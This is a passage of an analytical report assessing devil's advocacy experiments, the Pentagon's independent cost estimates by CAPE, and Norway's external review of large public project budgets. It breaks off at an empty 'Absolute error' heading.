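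Other experiments compared the two methods with an "expert" approach, in which people receive a recommendation that nobody challenges. This is arguably closer to the situation that murder boards are supposed to improve, as in the planning of the Iran mission. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found devil's advocacy more effective than the expert approach. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, a later paper by Valacich and Schwenk, is more positive about dialectical inquiry too. It describes past research as showing that both methods improve group performance over the expert approach.

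It is less clear which method is better. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies published since Mason's 1969 work on dialectical inquiry. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case studies and field studies in organisations supported dialectical inquiry. Part of the difference may be due to the participants, since most of the experimental groups were students and the case and field studies involved practising managers. The managers also had leaders who took part, and Fjermestad considers leadership a factor missing from the experiments. But a case study usually has no comparison group, and a company whose executives are willing to spend days debating their assumptions may differ from other companies in many ways.

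Experiments with managers have not settled the matter either. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) used a business game with final-year students and experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry put their simulated companies in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or consensus did. Participants were also most satisfied with dialectical inquiry, the reverse of what earlier experiments had found.

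Many of the early experiments asked people to learn to predict a number from several imperfect clues, such as a company's profits from information about its market. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which people received the material could affect the results, and questioned how earlier researchers had applied both methods. If people predict differently because they read the criticism last, an experiment may partly measure the effect of reading order. Results may also depend on whether participants argue with each other or only read someone else's critique, a distinction that mattered in Fjermestad's review. A murder board involves live argument, so experiments with written critiques are a poorer guide to what it can do.

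### Critics who mean it

A devil's advocate may not believe the objections they raise. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared several versions of a devil's advocate with a person who really disagreed, and the real dissenter did more to stimulate other people's thinking than any of the devil's advocates. Popular Science's *Does playing devil's advocate do more harm than good?* concludes from Nemeth's work that a devil's advocate is less persuasive than a dissenter who believes the argument. A critic can still be useful without persuading anyone, by making people check something they had taken for granted.

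Assigned dissent and real disagreement may also work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey studied escalation, the tendency to keep investing in a losing course of action. Participants first decided individually how to divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups of three, some whose members shared a preference and some whose members did not, and had one member of certain groups play devil's advocate. Over several rounds of decisions, escalation fell in groups that had both a devil's advocate and real disagreement.

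Organisations are most likely to appoint a devil's advocate when everyone already agrees, but the experiment gives little reason to expect much benefit in that situation. This fits the finding mentioned by Boyle and colleagues that groups did not significantly distort information when each option had a real supporter. Less escalation may not have been an improvement, though, because people who stop investing after early losses will sometimes abandon a project that would have recovered.

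The main argument for assigning a critic is that it makes dissent safer. If the manager of Klein's software team had told one developer to attack the plan, that person could have brought up the faster method without seeming disloyal. An organisation can also assign a critic to every important decision instead of relying on someone to raise a sincere objection.

Being told to criticise doesn't remove the discomfort of doing it. In a 2014 study described by Popular Science, Jamieson and colleagues found that people assigned to give others negative feedback felt a threat to their sense of belonging. Critics who feel this way may choose objections that are easy to answer. Their colleagues may also ignore a serious objection because they think the critic is only playing a part.

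Listeners have good reason to discount an assigned critic's objections somewhat. Suppose an engineer sincerely objects to 80 percent of flawed plans and 10 percent of sound ones. An objection from this engineer multiplies by eight the odds that a plan is flawed, even if the listener can't follow the technical details. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so listeners learn nothing from the fact that he objected and have to judge the argument itself. A panel of assigned critics is therefore much more useful to a decision maker who understands the subject, or has an adviser who does, than to one who has to rely on how worried the experts look.

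Assigned critics may be more useful if they put more work into the role. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth contrasts ten minutes of playing devil's advocate with spending several days writing pages on why a decision is wrong and then answering questions about them. The longer exercise makes people recognise the disadvantages of a decision as well as its advantages, and Nemeth considers it about as close as an organisation can get to authentic dissent without a real dissenter. A murder board could give each member a few days with the full proposal and ask for a written case against it. It could also recruit people who already have doubts, who wouldn't have to pretend to disagree.

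### From small groups to murder boards

How well the experiments apply to murder boards depends partly on the experimental tasks, most of which had answers that researchers could score. *Uncovering hidden profiles* tested devil's advocacy on a problem in which people can find the best option only by pooling what they know. Suppose three managers are choosing between two sites for a factory. All three know site A's two advantages. Site B has three advantages, each known to a different manager. They all arrive at the meeting preferring A, by two advantages to one, although B has more overall.

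In the experiment, groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. But people start out preferring the wrong option in this kind of task, so almost anything that makes them think again is likely to improve their score. Real teams are sometimes right the first time. If criticism led groups to correct 30 percent of their wrong first choices and abandon 10 percent of their right ones, it would increase the number of right decisions only if more than a quarter of first choices were wrong.

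| Result for 100 decisions | All first choices wrong | 80 right and 20 wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong choices corrected | 30 | 6 |
| Right choices abandoned | 0 | 8 |
| Change in number of right choices | +30 | −2 |

The same critic does a lot of good in the laboratory but slight harm in an organisation that usually chooses well. Whether a critic is worthwhile also depends on how serious the mistakes are. Correcting six disastrous choices would be worth abandoning eight good ones if the alternatives to the good ones were nearly as good. An organisation needs records of its past proposals to estimate how often its first choices were wrong, and therefore which column of the table applies to it.

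*Uncovering hidden profiles* cites similar experiments which suggest that the benefit may also shrink when more of the important information is scattered. In a large weapons programme, one engineer may know about a problem with the software and another about a problem with the radios, and a panel of critics can't ask about either unless it knows where to look. A pre-mortem with both engineers in the room might do better.

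The experimental groups were also small and temporary. Greitemeyer and colleagues used groups of three, whose members had no careers to protect and no future projects together. In a real organisation, a board member may go easy on a presenter who will be reviewing their work next year, and staff on a rehearsal board may go easy on a witness who is their boss. An outside panel does have one advantage over a devil's advocate within a team, though, because the team doesn't have to work with the panel's members after a harsh review. In the hidden profile experiment, the devil's advocacy groups had more affective conflict, or personal friction, which could make it harder to carry out even a good decision.

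In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) studied middle managers rather than students, and over more than one session. The managers were involved in strategic planning and were rising quickly in their careers. This was still a laboratory study, so they were not defending a programme on which their next promotion depended.

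That difference matters when estimates are optimistic. In a typical experiment, participants gain nothing by making a plan look cheap, and the critic doesn't face a sponsor who knows more about the project and wants it approved. The prediction tasks most closely resemble cost estimation, but a student who predicts too low a number has only made a mistake, while a programme manager who does so may get the programme funded. The experiments therefore support using critics against honest mistakes more than against strategic misrepresentation. A well-informed murder board might expose a misleading estimate by asking how the sponsor arrived at it, but it would need time with the underlying data as well as skill at questioning.

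Even sincere critics may have trouble correcting a low estimate because of anchoring, the tendency to keep one's own estimate close to the first number one hears. If a sponsor presents a cost of $100 million, board members may argue about whether the true figure is $110 million or $120 million when similar projects have cost $200 million. People can partly correct for anchoring. Fasolo and colleagues describe an experiment by Nagtegaal and colleagues in which people rating employees' performance reduced anchoring by considering the opposite of their initial belief. The same review describes dialectical bootstrapping, in which a person makes a second estimate from a different perspective and averages it with the first. If the true cost is $200 million and a board member estimates $120 million and then $180 million, the average of $150 million is closer than the first estimate but still $50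 million too low. To do better, somebody would have to work out the cost without starting from the sponsor's number.

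## Independent cost estimates in US defence programmes

The US Department of Defense has a permanent office, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), that estimates what its weapons will cost. CAPE advises the Secretary of Defense, and its analysts don't answer to the Army, Navy or Air Force officials who want a programme approved. Congress created it in 2009 to replace the Cost Analysis Improvement Group, whose estimate for the Future Combat System was at least $39 billion higher than the Army's. That group dated from 1972, so there are decades of estimates to compare with what weapons actually cost, a kind of evidence that the experiments on pre-mortems and assigned critics don't provide.

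### Who makes the estimate and who uses it

A major weapons programme needs approval at several milestones. The U.S. Code section *Independent cost estimate required before approval* prohibits officials from letting such a programme enter engineering development or, later, production without an independent estimate. CAPE must make the estimate or approve someone else's. The approval to start development, known as Milestone B (Milestone II until 2000), matters most for judging accuracy because it sets the baseline from which officials later measure cost growth.

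The estimate covers the whole life of the weapon, including development, purchase, operation, trained staff and disposal. Much of the data comes from contractors. The Defense Acquisition University's guide for Pentagon staff, *Cost Estimation/Affordability*, says contractors must report their costs on every contract worth more than $50 million in a major programme. CAPE's database covers about 850 weapons programmes and takes figures directly from the companies' business systems, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's 2023 report to Congress, *Effectiveness of the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation*.

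When the independent analysts and a service disagree, a few assumptions usually explain most of the gap. *The Accuracy of Independent Estimates of the Procurement Costs of Major Systems* (McNicol, Tyson and colleagues, 2005), a study by the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), gives the example of the learning curve, the rate at which workers get faster as they build more of the same thing. If a service assumes that the labour per aircraft falls by 15 percent every time the number built doubles, it expects the hundredth aircraft to need 34 percent of the labour that the first one took, while analysts who assume 10 percent expect it to need 50 percent. Both assumptions sound reasonable, so it helps to know how quickly labour fell on earlier aircraft.

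The decision maker has to consider the independent estimate but doesn't have to accept it. The Pentagon's policy is to budget at CAPE's figure unless the decision maker specifically approves another. This is stronger than the practice of the 1980s and 1990s, when the service's figure was used unless somebody argued successfully for changing it. Since October 2016, however, the law has made the service's own acquisition chief the usual decision maker for new major programmes. CAPE has no decision-making authority, so a service can now, in principle, consider CAPE's estimate and approve its own instead.

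The military services often object that a higher estimate is self-fulfilling, because managers and contractors will spend whatever they are given. The Pentagon responds by having managers aim for a lower "should cost" target within the budget. The law also bars officials from using the independent estimate in contract negotiations.

### A test of the warnings

The Pentagon used independent estimates for more than thirty years before anyone published a direct check of their accuracy, as far as McNicol and colleagues could tell. They began with 63 programmes that had passed Milestone II between 1985 and 1998, and found usable data for 25. For each of the 25, they compared the estimated cost of buying the weapons with later figures, adjusting for inflation, changes in the number bought and improvements the Pentagon had chosen to add.

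An estimate counted as too low if the cost grew by more than 25 percent, the point at which the law made the Pentagon justify a programme to Congress. It counted as too high if the cost fell by more than 25 percent, and as acceptable otherwise.

In those years the independent estimate served mainly as a warning. Under an informal rule, officials raised cost as an issue at the Defense Acquisition Board if the independent figure was more than 10 percent above the service's. This probably happened for 8 of the 25 programmes. For the other 17, the board treated the rough agreement between the two figures as a sign that the service's estimate was realistic.

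| | Service's estimate too low | Service's estimate not too low | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| No warning | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Total | 8 | 17 | 25 |

The warnings caught six of the eight estimates that were too low (75 percent), and two of the eight warnings were false alarms (25 percent). Without the warnings, the board could only have known that about a third of the services' estimates were too low (8 of 25). An estimate that drew a warning had a 75 percent chance of being too low, compared with 12 percent for one that did not (2 of 17).

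This pattern is unlikely to be luck. Eight warnings assigned at random would have caught six or more of the low estimates only about 4 times in 1,000. But eight low estimates are too few to measure the success rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 97 percent.

The results also depend heavily on judgement. Costs grew by more than 25 percent in six of the 17 programmes without a warning, but McNicol and colleagues counted only two of these as low estimates. They excluded the other four because earlier IDA research suggested that something other than a bad estimate was a major cause. They described these decisions as the largest uncertainty in their numbers. If the service's estimate was actually the cause in all four cases, the warnings caught only 6 of 12 low estimates.

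The researchers also relied on judgement to classify four of the six successful warnings, because they could not calculate the relevant cost growth. Two of the four programmes used unprecedented contracting strategies. The Pentagon cancelled a third during development and restructured the fourth after it failed to win approval the first time. In each case, the researchers judged that the independent analysts had correctly identified a serious flaw in the service's estimate.

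| Method of scoring | Low estimates caught | Warnings that were right | Programmes without a warning whose estimates were too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 17 |
| Blaming the estimate for the four excused overruns | 6 of 12 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 17 |
| Also leaving out the four warnings scored by judgement | 2 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 17 |

The last row is too harsh on the independent estimates, because one of the warnings it leaves out was almost certainly right. That warning appears to concern the only programme that the Pentagon funded entirely at the independent figure. The weapons still cost 20 to 25 percent more than the independent figure, which was itself nearly double the service's, so the final cost was well over twice the service's estimate. The researchers found no sign that the larger budget had caused the higher cost. The Pentagon had not taken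 money back without cutting the programme, and it had not added features within the same budget. But one programme can't settle whether high estimates are self-fulfilling.

The study gives more support to independent estimates as a way of spotting trouble than as a source of accurate numbers. In the four flagged programmes with calculable results, the independent estimate was closer to the final cost in two and the service's estimate was closer in two. The researchers rated none of the four independent estimates as acceptable, although one was just inside the 25 percent limit.

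The study would have counted a $4 billion estimate as "acceptable" whether the weapons ended up costing $3.1 billion or $4.9 billion. It also left out development costs, where new technology can cause the most trouble.

The two estimates may have agreed partly because one was sometimes based on the other. Until 1992 the cost group mostly reviewed the service's estimate and replaced the parts it objected to. Analysts who work this way start from the sponsor's number, so they risk anchoring on it, just as a murder board does. But only a few of the 25 programmes date from that period.

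Missing records are a bigger problem. For 33 of the original 63 programmes, the researchers could not find one or both of the estimates. If the Pentagon was more likely to keep records for well-run programmes, the 25 in the study may not be typical. The researchers had the board's decision memoranda for 21 of the 25, but none recorded which estimate the board had used for its funding decision. In 14 of the 25 programmes, the approved funding was more than 10 percent below both estimates, probably because the board had approved a different version of the programme from the one the analysts had costed.

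The warnings seldom led the Pentagon to budget at the independent estimate. It funded five of the eight flagged programmes entirely at the service's figure. It restructured a sixth, largely because of the independent estimate, but funded the new version at the service's figure too. It funded one of the remaining two at a mixture of the two estimates and the other at the full independent estimate.

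### Cost growth before and after the reforms

Researchers have also looked at whether cost growth fell when the Pentagon introduced or strengthened independent estimates. This comparison depends on when several changes happened.

| Year | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 1969 | Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard reforms weapons contracts and the approval process |
| 1972 | The Pentagon sets up the Cost Analysis Improvement Group |
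| 1983 | An independent estimate becomes compulsory before development and before production |
| 1992 | The group takes full responsibility for the compulsory estimates and gains staff |
| 2009 | Congress creates CAPE |

Average cost growth was lower once the cost group could influence programmes, but the earlier sample is too small for this to be strong evidence that the group made a difference. McNicol and colleagues cite figures showing that the cost of buying weapons grew by an average of 30 percent in programmes approved in fiscal 1970 to 1973, before the group could have much influence, and by 16 percent in those approved over the next ten years. The earlier average comes from only 15 systems, 6 of which had growth of at least 30 percent. If three of those six had stayed below that level, the share with growth that high would have been 20 percent, the same as in the following decade.

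The later changes had no visible effect on the average. It was still 16 percent for programmes approved in the nine years after the 1983 law, and 18 percent for those approved from 1993 to 1997, when the group had more staff and power. McNicol and colleagues say the Pentagon enforced its policy on realistic costs less strictly in the mid-1990s, which may have hidden a benefit from the larger staff.

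A later IDA study, McNicol's *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2018), covers a longer period and uses a broader measure, the cost of developing and buying each unit. It found that growth in this cost averaged about 74 percent before Packard's reforms and about 37 percent afterwards. The fall remained after McNicol allowed for how long programmes lasted and how tight budgets were. It came from a sharp drop in the number of programmes with extreme cost growth, while ordinary programmes did not improve much.

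The cost group can't be credited with all of the improvement, because Packard made other changes around the same time. Before 1969, the Pentagon often had contractors compete to offer a fixed price for development, production and some maintenance together, which committed them to a price for a weapon they had not yet designed. Packard ended these contracts. He also required more work on risky technologies before full development, a policy known as "fly before you buy". McNicol attributes a substantial part of the improvement to the change in contracts alone. The cost group started work only three years later, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

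McNicol found no further significant fall in cost growth linked to the many policy changes between fiscal 1980 and 2009. The 1983 law, which made independent estimates compulsory, falls within that period and apparently did little to reduce cost growth. But it mostly formalised what the cost group had already been doing for a decade. Programmes approved before the law often had some kind of independent review too, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would happen without one. It suggests that an organisation with a working review should not expect much from making it compulsory.

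The findings for the later years are also somewhat uncertain, because McNicol's statistical analysis leaves out four of the five programmes approved in the late 1990s that had very high cost growth. Those four were still unfinished in 2016. McNicol suspects that the high cost growth in the five programmes came from unsuccessful experiments with contracts rather than a general weakening of the approval process.

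#### Errors in the approved baseline

McNicol found that most of the growth in programme costs came from mistakes in the cost figure, which independent estimates are supposed to catch before a programme is approved. Unit costs grew by an average of 37 percent in the 45 completed programmes approved between fiscal 1987 and 2002, when budgets were tight.

| Source of growth | Percentage points |
| --- | --- |
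| Later decisions to buy more capability | 12 |
| Management failures and outside events after approval | 4 |
| Unrealistic assumptions in the approved baseline | 21 |
| Total | 37 |

The division is approximate. The Pentagon's analysts counted as a mistake any cost increase that did not clearly result from a decision, which may have inflated the figure for unrealistic baselines. McNicol also had to infer the 4 points for management failures and outside events by comparing years of tight budgets with years of generous ones.

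Still, all 45 programmes came after the 1983 law. If they had the independent estimates that the law required, either those estimates were also too low or officials approved a lower figure. McNicol and colleagues found examples of both in 2005. In two of the eight flagged programmes, the independent estimate was more than 25 percent too low, and in most of the eight the Pentagon used the service's figure in its budget.

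Competition for money gives sponsors a reason to propose unrealistic baselines, especially when budgets are tight. But programmes approved when budgets were tight had much higher cost growth only if they continued into years of generous budgets. McNicol suggests that an underfunded programme may at first deliver less than promised. When budgets improve, the Pentagon can pay for what was missing, and the original mistake appears as cost growth.

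McNicol compares such a programme to ordering a Cadillac with enough money for a Chevrolet. Much of the later increase is the rest of the Cadillac's price, although finding the money in a hurry disrupts other programmes and adds some expense. A realistic estimate would not make the expensive weapon much cheaper, but it would give the Pentagon a chance to choose a cheaper one at the start. An organisation that looks only at cost overruns could miss this benefit, because that choice doesn't show up as a smaller overrun on the expensive weapon.

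### The fall from 27 to 3 percent

The Office of the Secretary of Defense reports much better results since 2009. It says median cost growth was 27 percent for major programmes that passed Milestone B in the ten years before the 2009 act, and 3 percent for those that passed in the ten years after. It attributes the drop to better cost estimates and other policies that followed the act. When the House passed a bill to abolish CAPE, the Biden administration opposed it and credited CAPE with the improvement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2024).

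The comparison is flawed because the newer programmes had less time for their costs to grow, and the report mentions no adjustment for this. If approvals were spread evenly over each decade, the older programmes had been running for about 18 years on average when the report came out in January 2023, and the newer ones for about 8. At a steady rate of growth, a programme whose costs grew by 27 percent in 18 years would have seen growth of 12 percent after 8, so age alone could account for more than half of the apparent improvement. It would not account for all of it unless growth tends to come late in a programme's life.

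Large increases can take years to appear. The Air Force's Sentinel missile started development in 2020, just too late to be included in CAPE's comparison. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) puts the missile's cost at more than $129 billion, nearly $35 billion (about 37 percent) above the original estimate. The Air Force reported to Congress in January 2024 that the programme had breached its cost limit, so anyone checking the programme in its first three years could have thought it was going well.

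Budgets also changed between the two decades. The older group includes programmes approved in the last years of tight budgets before 2003, some of which continued into a period of higher spending. McNicol found that this combination produces especially high cost growth. The Pentagon was under budget pressure again between 2011 and 2016, soon after many of the newer programmes started. Underfunded programmes may have responded by delivering less, in which case their costs could still rise later.

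Median cost growth is a poor measure of the damage because it doesn't reflect the size of the worst overruns. If nine programmes grow by 3 percent and two double in cost, the median is 3 percent but the average is about 21 percent. The improvement that McNicol found after 1969 came mainly from fewer programmes with extreme cost growth, so an evaluation of CAPE should also report how many of the newer programmes had such growth. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reports that serious breaches of the legal cost limits fell from 6.25 a year before the act to 2.27 a year afterwards. This is supporting evidence, but the number of breaches also depends on how many programmes the limits cover.

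From 2016 some expensive programmes could avoid those limits by using the "middle tier", a faster route Congress had created for weapons that a service expects to prototype or field within five years. The law does not class middle-tier efforts as major defence acquisition programmes, however much they cost. If services moved risky projects to this route, the remaining major programmes could have looked better even if estimating had not improved.

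CAPE's staffing doesn't fit the favourable account very well either. The Pentagon planned to expand CAPE's civilian staff to 210 after the 2009 act, but cut it to a low of 120 in fiscal 2020. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 study by RAND, a research organisation, which found that CAPE had too few people and too little data to do all its legally required cost work rigorously. If CAPE's own estimates were the main reason for the improvement, one would expect the cuts to have done some harm, though its growing database may have helped it become more productive.

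#### The shrinking gap between estimates

The median gap between CAPE's cost estimates and the services' own fell from 6.9 to 2.1 percent. The Office of the Secretary of Defense counts this as a success and says it led to fewer breaches. One explanation is that the services now use better data and methods, perhaps because they know CAPE will check their work. In that case, an independent estimate could do a lot of good even if it never triggered a warning. A less comforting explanation is that CAPE's analysts have come to rely on the same assumptions as the services, or that they give way in disputes.

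Suppose a weapon will cost $110 million, and the service estimates $100 million while CAPE estimates $107 million. If the service raises its estimate to $105 million, the gap between the estimates shrinks to about 2 percent and the decision maker has better information. If CAPE lowers its estimate to $102 million instead, the gap also shrinks to 2 percent, but the decision maker has worse information than before.

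To find out which of these happened, researchers would need to compare both sets of estimates with each programme's final cost, and to know how the estimates changed during the weeks or months when the two sides were discussing them. The report provides neither. As with the Norwegian road projects, the averages changed, but the evidence does not show that individual estimates became more accurate.

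The 27 to 3 percent claim is therefore weak evidence for CAPE. Costs probably grew more slowly in at least some of the newer programmes, since age alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. But the 2009 act was part of a wider set of reforms, and no similar group of programmes went without CAPE's estimates.

### The 2026 defence act

The House bill for fiscal 2024 would have closed CAPE and repealed the legal requirement for independent estimates, but Congress left both measures out of the final act. Some members had complained that CAPE was not open enough about its work. The act instead required the Pentagon to set up a separate team to criticise CAPE's methods, assumptions and data.

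The defence act for fiscal 2026 put more emphasis on speed. President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The House Armed Services Committee's summary of the reforms, *Reforming Acquisition to Deliver for Our Warfighters*, says the act will get equipment to troops faster and free smaller programmes from excessive regulation. The summary does not mention independent cost estimates.

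The main requirement is still in force. PolicyRisk's *Independent cost estimate required before approval*, a guide to federal law updated in April 2026, lists a cost estimate made or approved by CAPE as a condition for starting both development and production. The 2026 act did rewrite a related rule. According to PolicyRisk, officials could previously move spare money out of a programme only if a cost estimate made with CAPE's agreement showed that the programme didn't need it.

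Congress also seems to have removed a requirement for an additional independent estimate at Milestone A, before a programme began to develop its key technologies. This slightly earlier change may matter more. The requirement appears in an older version of the law, reproduced in Civic Source's *Independent cost estimate required before approval*, under which analysts had to identify the assumptions that could most affect the cost. It is missing from PolicyRisk's text of the law without the 2026 act, so Congress had probably removed it before that act. It probably did so in the act for fiscal 2025, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) says streamlined approval at Milestone A.

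By the time a programme reaches Milestone B, the Pentagon has usually settled many of the features that determine its cost. Dropping the earlier estimate therefore removes a warning at the stage when the plan would be easiest to change. But analysts also know least about a weapon at that stage, so the earlier estimates may have been the least accurate.

It will also become harder to check estimates against actual costs. GAO (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon had found critical growth in operating and support costs in 14 of the 36 weapon systems it reviewed for fiscal 2023 and 2024. One test for critical growth was a rise of at least 25 percent above the latest independent estimate. According to RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026), this annual report is the last, because the 2026 legislation ended the requirement. Some systems were not reviewed because the military could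 not determine their original estimates.

### GAO's 2026 assessment

GAO's main annual review of weapons continues. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, with a total planned cost of more than $2.4 trillion. Costs had risen since the previous year in 46 of the 72 major programmes with available data, by a total of $122 billion. They had fallen in 16, by a total of $47 billion, and stayed the same in 10. GAO also reports a rise of $51.8 billion for the major programmes that it had assessed the year before. (The increases and decreases in the 72 programmes come to a net rise of about $75 billion, so the two totals presumably cover different groups.)

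These numbers include changes unrelated to bad estimates, so they don't directly contradict CAPE's median of 3 percent. For example, part of the increase came from a decision to buy more aircraft carriers, and one aircraft programme became cheaper when its managers changed how they calculated inflation. But the numbers still show that compulsory independent estimates have not brought costs under control.

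Cost totals can improve when a programme fails. The Army ended its M-10 Booker combat vehicle after more than seven years of development, and this appears as a 62 percent fall in cost. The Space Force ended a control system for GPS satellites in April 2026, after more than 13 years and over $7 billion. The Navy began building a new class of frigate before completing the design, and later cut the planned fleet from 20 ships to 2. A realistic cost estimate might have made the Pentagon think harder about each of these programmes, but it is not cost analysts' job to establish whether a design will work.

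Schedules appear optimistic too. The 43 major programmes that had delivered an initial capability took an average of 11 years to do so. Another 17 that had not yet delivered one were expected to take more than 12 years on average. In eight programmes that GAO examined in detail, managers had postponed tests or other intermediate steps without postponing the delivery date to match. GAO expects the average delay to grow as the managers of these programmes admit that their dates are unrealistic.

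In the assessment, GAO also reviewed 23 middle-tier programmes, with a planned cost of at least $49 billion. Seven of them were new that year. The law requiring an independent estimate before development doesn't apply to these programmes because they don't count as major, although the Pentagon says it has procedures for estimating their costs. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the middle tier with immature technology, which makes their costs especially hard to predict.

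## External review of cost estimates in public infrastructure

The Pentagon's independent analysts belong to the same department as the services whose programmes they check. Norway instead hires private consultants, who since 2000 have had to review the cost of most large state projects before Parliament approves the money. The rule covers roads, railways, buildings, defence equipment and computer systems. By early 2025 consultants had reviewed 237 projects at this stage, and 152 of those were complete. This gives researchers a much larger sample than the 25 US programmes that McNicol and colleagues could check.

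### How the Norwegian scheme works

Norway introduced the scheme after a run of scandals over public projects in the 1980s and 1990s. A government working group examined 11 projects and found that 8 had gone over budget. *The Norwegian state project model*, a presentation by a finance ministry official (Hanssen, 2025), lists the main problems the group found as growing scope, rising planning costs and rising contract costs.

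The rule first applied to projects expected to cost at least 500 million Norwegian kroner (about 60 million euros). The threshold is now 1 billion kroner, or 300 million for digital projects, according to *The quality assurance scheme* from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), which hosts a research programme on the scheme. Oil and gas investments are exempt, as are state-owned companies responsible for their own investments.

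The finance ministry selects the consultants through a competition, and seven groups of firms currently hold contracts. A firm that has already worked on a project can't review it. The ministry responsible for a project, such as the transport ministry for a road, commissions one of the groups in cooperation with the finance ministry. The responsible ministry therefore helps hire its own reviewer, but only from the finance ministry's list.

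Before the review, the agency that will run the project prepares a management plan, a complete cost estimate and at least two contract strategies. The consultants check these documents, assess what could go wrong and make their own estimate of how uncertain the cost is. They then recommend a budget and ways of keeping to it. NTNU says a review usually takes two to five months, but *In search of success* (Welde, 2025) gives an average of 195 days and a cost of about 230,000 euros.

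Both the agency and the consultants estimate a range of possible costs and the probability of each. The project has a 50 percent chance of costing no more than the P50 figure and an 85 percent chance of costing no more than the P85 figure. Parliament usually sets its limit slightly below P85, after deducting the value of features that the agency could drop if money ran short. The agency gets a lower target, usually P50. For a road, the figures might look like this:

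| Figure | Million kroner |
| --- | --- |
| Known costs | 1,000 |
| P50, the agency's target | 1,100 |
| P85 | 1,250 |
| Features the agency could drop | 30 |
| Parliament's limit | 1,220 |

The target is set below the limit so that the agency doesn't treat the whole reserve as its own money. *Room to Manoeuvre*, a paper on managing such reserves, describes how managers are tempted to spend them too quickly on better quality or faster progress, because early in a project there seems to be plenty left. If the road's managers had 1,220 million kroner from the start, they might pay for a better junction in the first year and have no reserve left when they hit bad rock in the third. With a target of 1,100 million, they must ask the ministry before spending the other 120 million.

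This protects only part of the reserve. The managers still control the 100 million between the known costs and their target, and the ministry may agree too readily when they ask for more.

### Road projects before and after 2000

In the main before-and-after comparison, Odeck and colleagues studied road projects with estimated costs above 500 million kroner. They measured each project's final cost against the budget, after adjusting for price changes.

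| | Estimated before 2000 | Estimated from 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projects | 18 | 22 |
| Average difference from budget | +13.0% | −10.8% |
| Median difference from budget | +6.5% | −10.8% |
| Largest overrun | 70.5% | 19.6% |
| Largest underrun | 22.7% | 47.0% |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 21.5 points | 17.2 points |
| Projects over budget | 13 (72%) | 6 (27%) |

A change of almost 24 points in the average is very unlikely to be chance, even with so few projects, but it is less clear how much of the change the consultants caused.

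Odeck and colleagues looked at smaller roads to see whether Norwegian road building had improved in general. The average overrun hardly changed on roads costing less than 50 million kroner, going from 10.9 to 11.4 percent, and it also changed little on roads costing 50 to 100 million. But roads costing more than 100 million, including many too small for the scheme, went from an average overrun of 9.4 percent to an average underrun of 3.8 percent.

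If that last group includes the 40 projects in the table, the averages imply that large roads outside the scheme went from about 7 percent over budget to between 1 and 2 percent over. This calculation is rough because the largest overruns and underruns reported for the two sets of projects don't match. Odeck and colleagues think the scheme may have led the road authority to estimate other large projects more carefully, since it uses the same process for them. Large projects may instead have been improving anyway, in which case part of the improvement inside the scheme would have happened without any consultants.

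Norway also changed how it built roads at about the same time. The road authority used to do much of the construction itself, but in 2003 the government turned the construction unit into a separate company that had to compete for contracts. Odeck, in *Do cost overruns of road projects improve after reorganization?*, compares 1,045 projects completed between 1993 and 2007 and credits this reform with much of the fall in overruns. Odeck accepts that external review probably explains some of the fall for large projects, but the data can't separate the two effects.

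#### Were the older budgets P85 figures?

The comparison also depends on what the older budgets represented. Odeck and colleagues treat them as P85 figures but don't explain how the road authority calculated them. Of the 18 projects, 13 went over budget. If the budgets were P85s, only about 3 should have, so the authority was very bad at estimating them. If they were central estimates, about 9 should have, so the authority did much less badly.

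Many of the older group's budgets may have been central estimates. Klakegg (2025) reports in *State of Norwegian Projects* that the road authority began using probabilities in its estimates only in the mid-1990s, and the older group includes projects estimated as early as 1993. Odeck describes the figures that went to Parliament as final design estimates, meant to be accurate to within 5 percent either way, so they seem unlikely to have included a large reserve.

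Klakegg's figures suggest that budgets for later projects of all kinds were about 10 percent higher than their P50s. If the older road budgets were central estimates, adding a similar reserve would have reduced the average overrun from 13 to about 3 percent. So up to 10 percentage points of the improvement could have come from including a reserve in the budgets given to Parliament, without any change in what the roads cost or in anyone's ability to predict it.

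#### Deliberate underspending

Budgets in the later group of projects were, if anything, slightly too low, although Odeck and colleagues conclude that the road authority now systematically overestimates costs. A P85 budget is meant to be high enough that about 85 percent of projects finish below it. Final costs in the later group had a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a spread of about 17 percent of the budget, so the average project should have finished about 18 percent below a well-judged P85. The average was only 10.8 percent below, and 27 percent of the projects went over budget instead of about 15 percent. However, even with perfect P85s, six or more of the 22 projects would go over budget by chance about one time in ten.

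This also casts doubt on the finding that the consultants were more accurate than the authority. On average, final costs were 3 percent below the consultants' figures and 11 percent below the authority's, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. Odeck and colleagues took the smaller gap as a sign of greater accuracy. But if both figures were P85s, costs should have come in well below them. If the consultants' errors were as widely spread as the authority's, costs would have exceeded about 43 percent of the consultants' figures. That would be good for central estimates, but costs should exceed only about 15 percent of P85s.

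#### Absolute error

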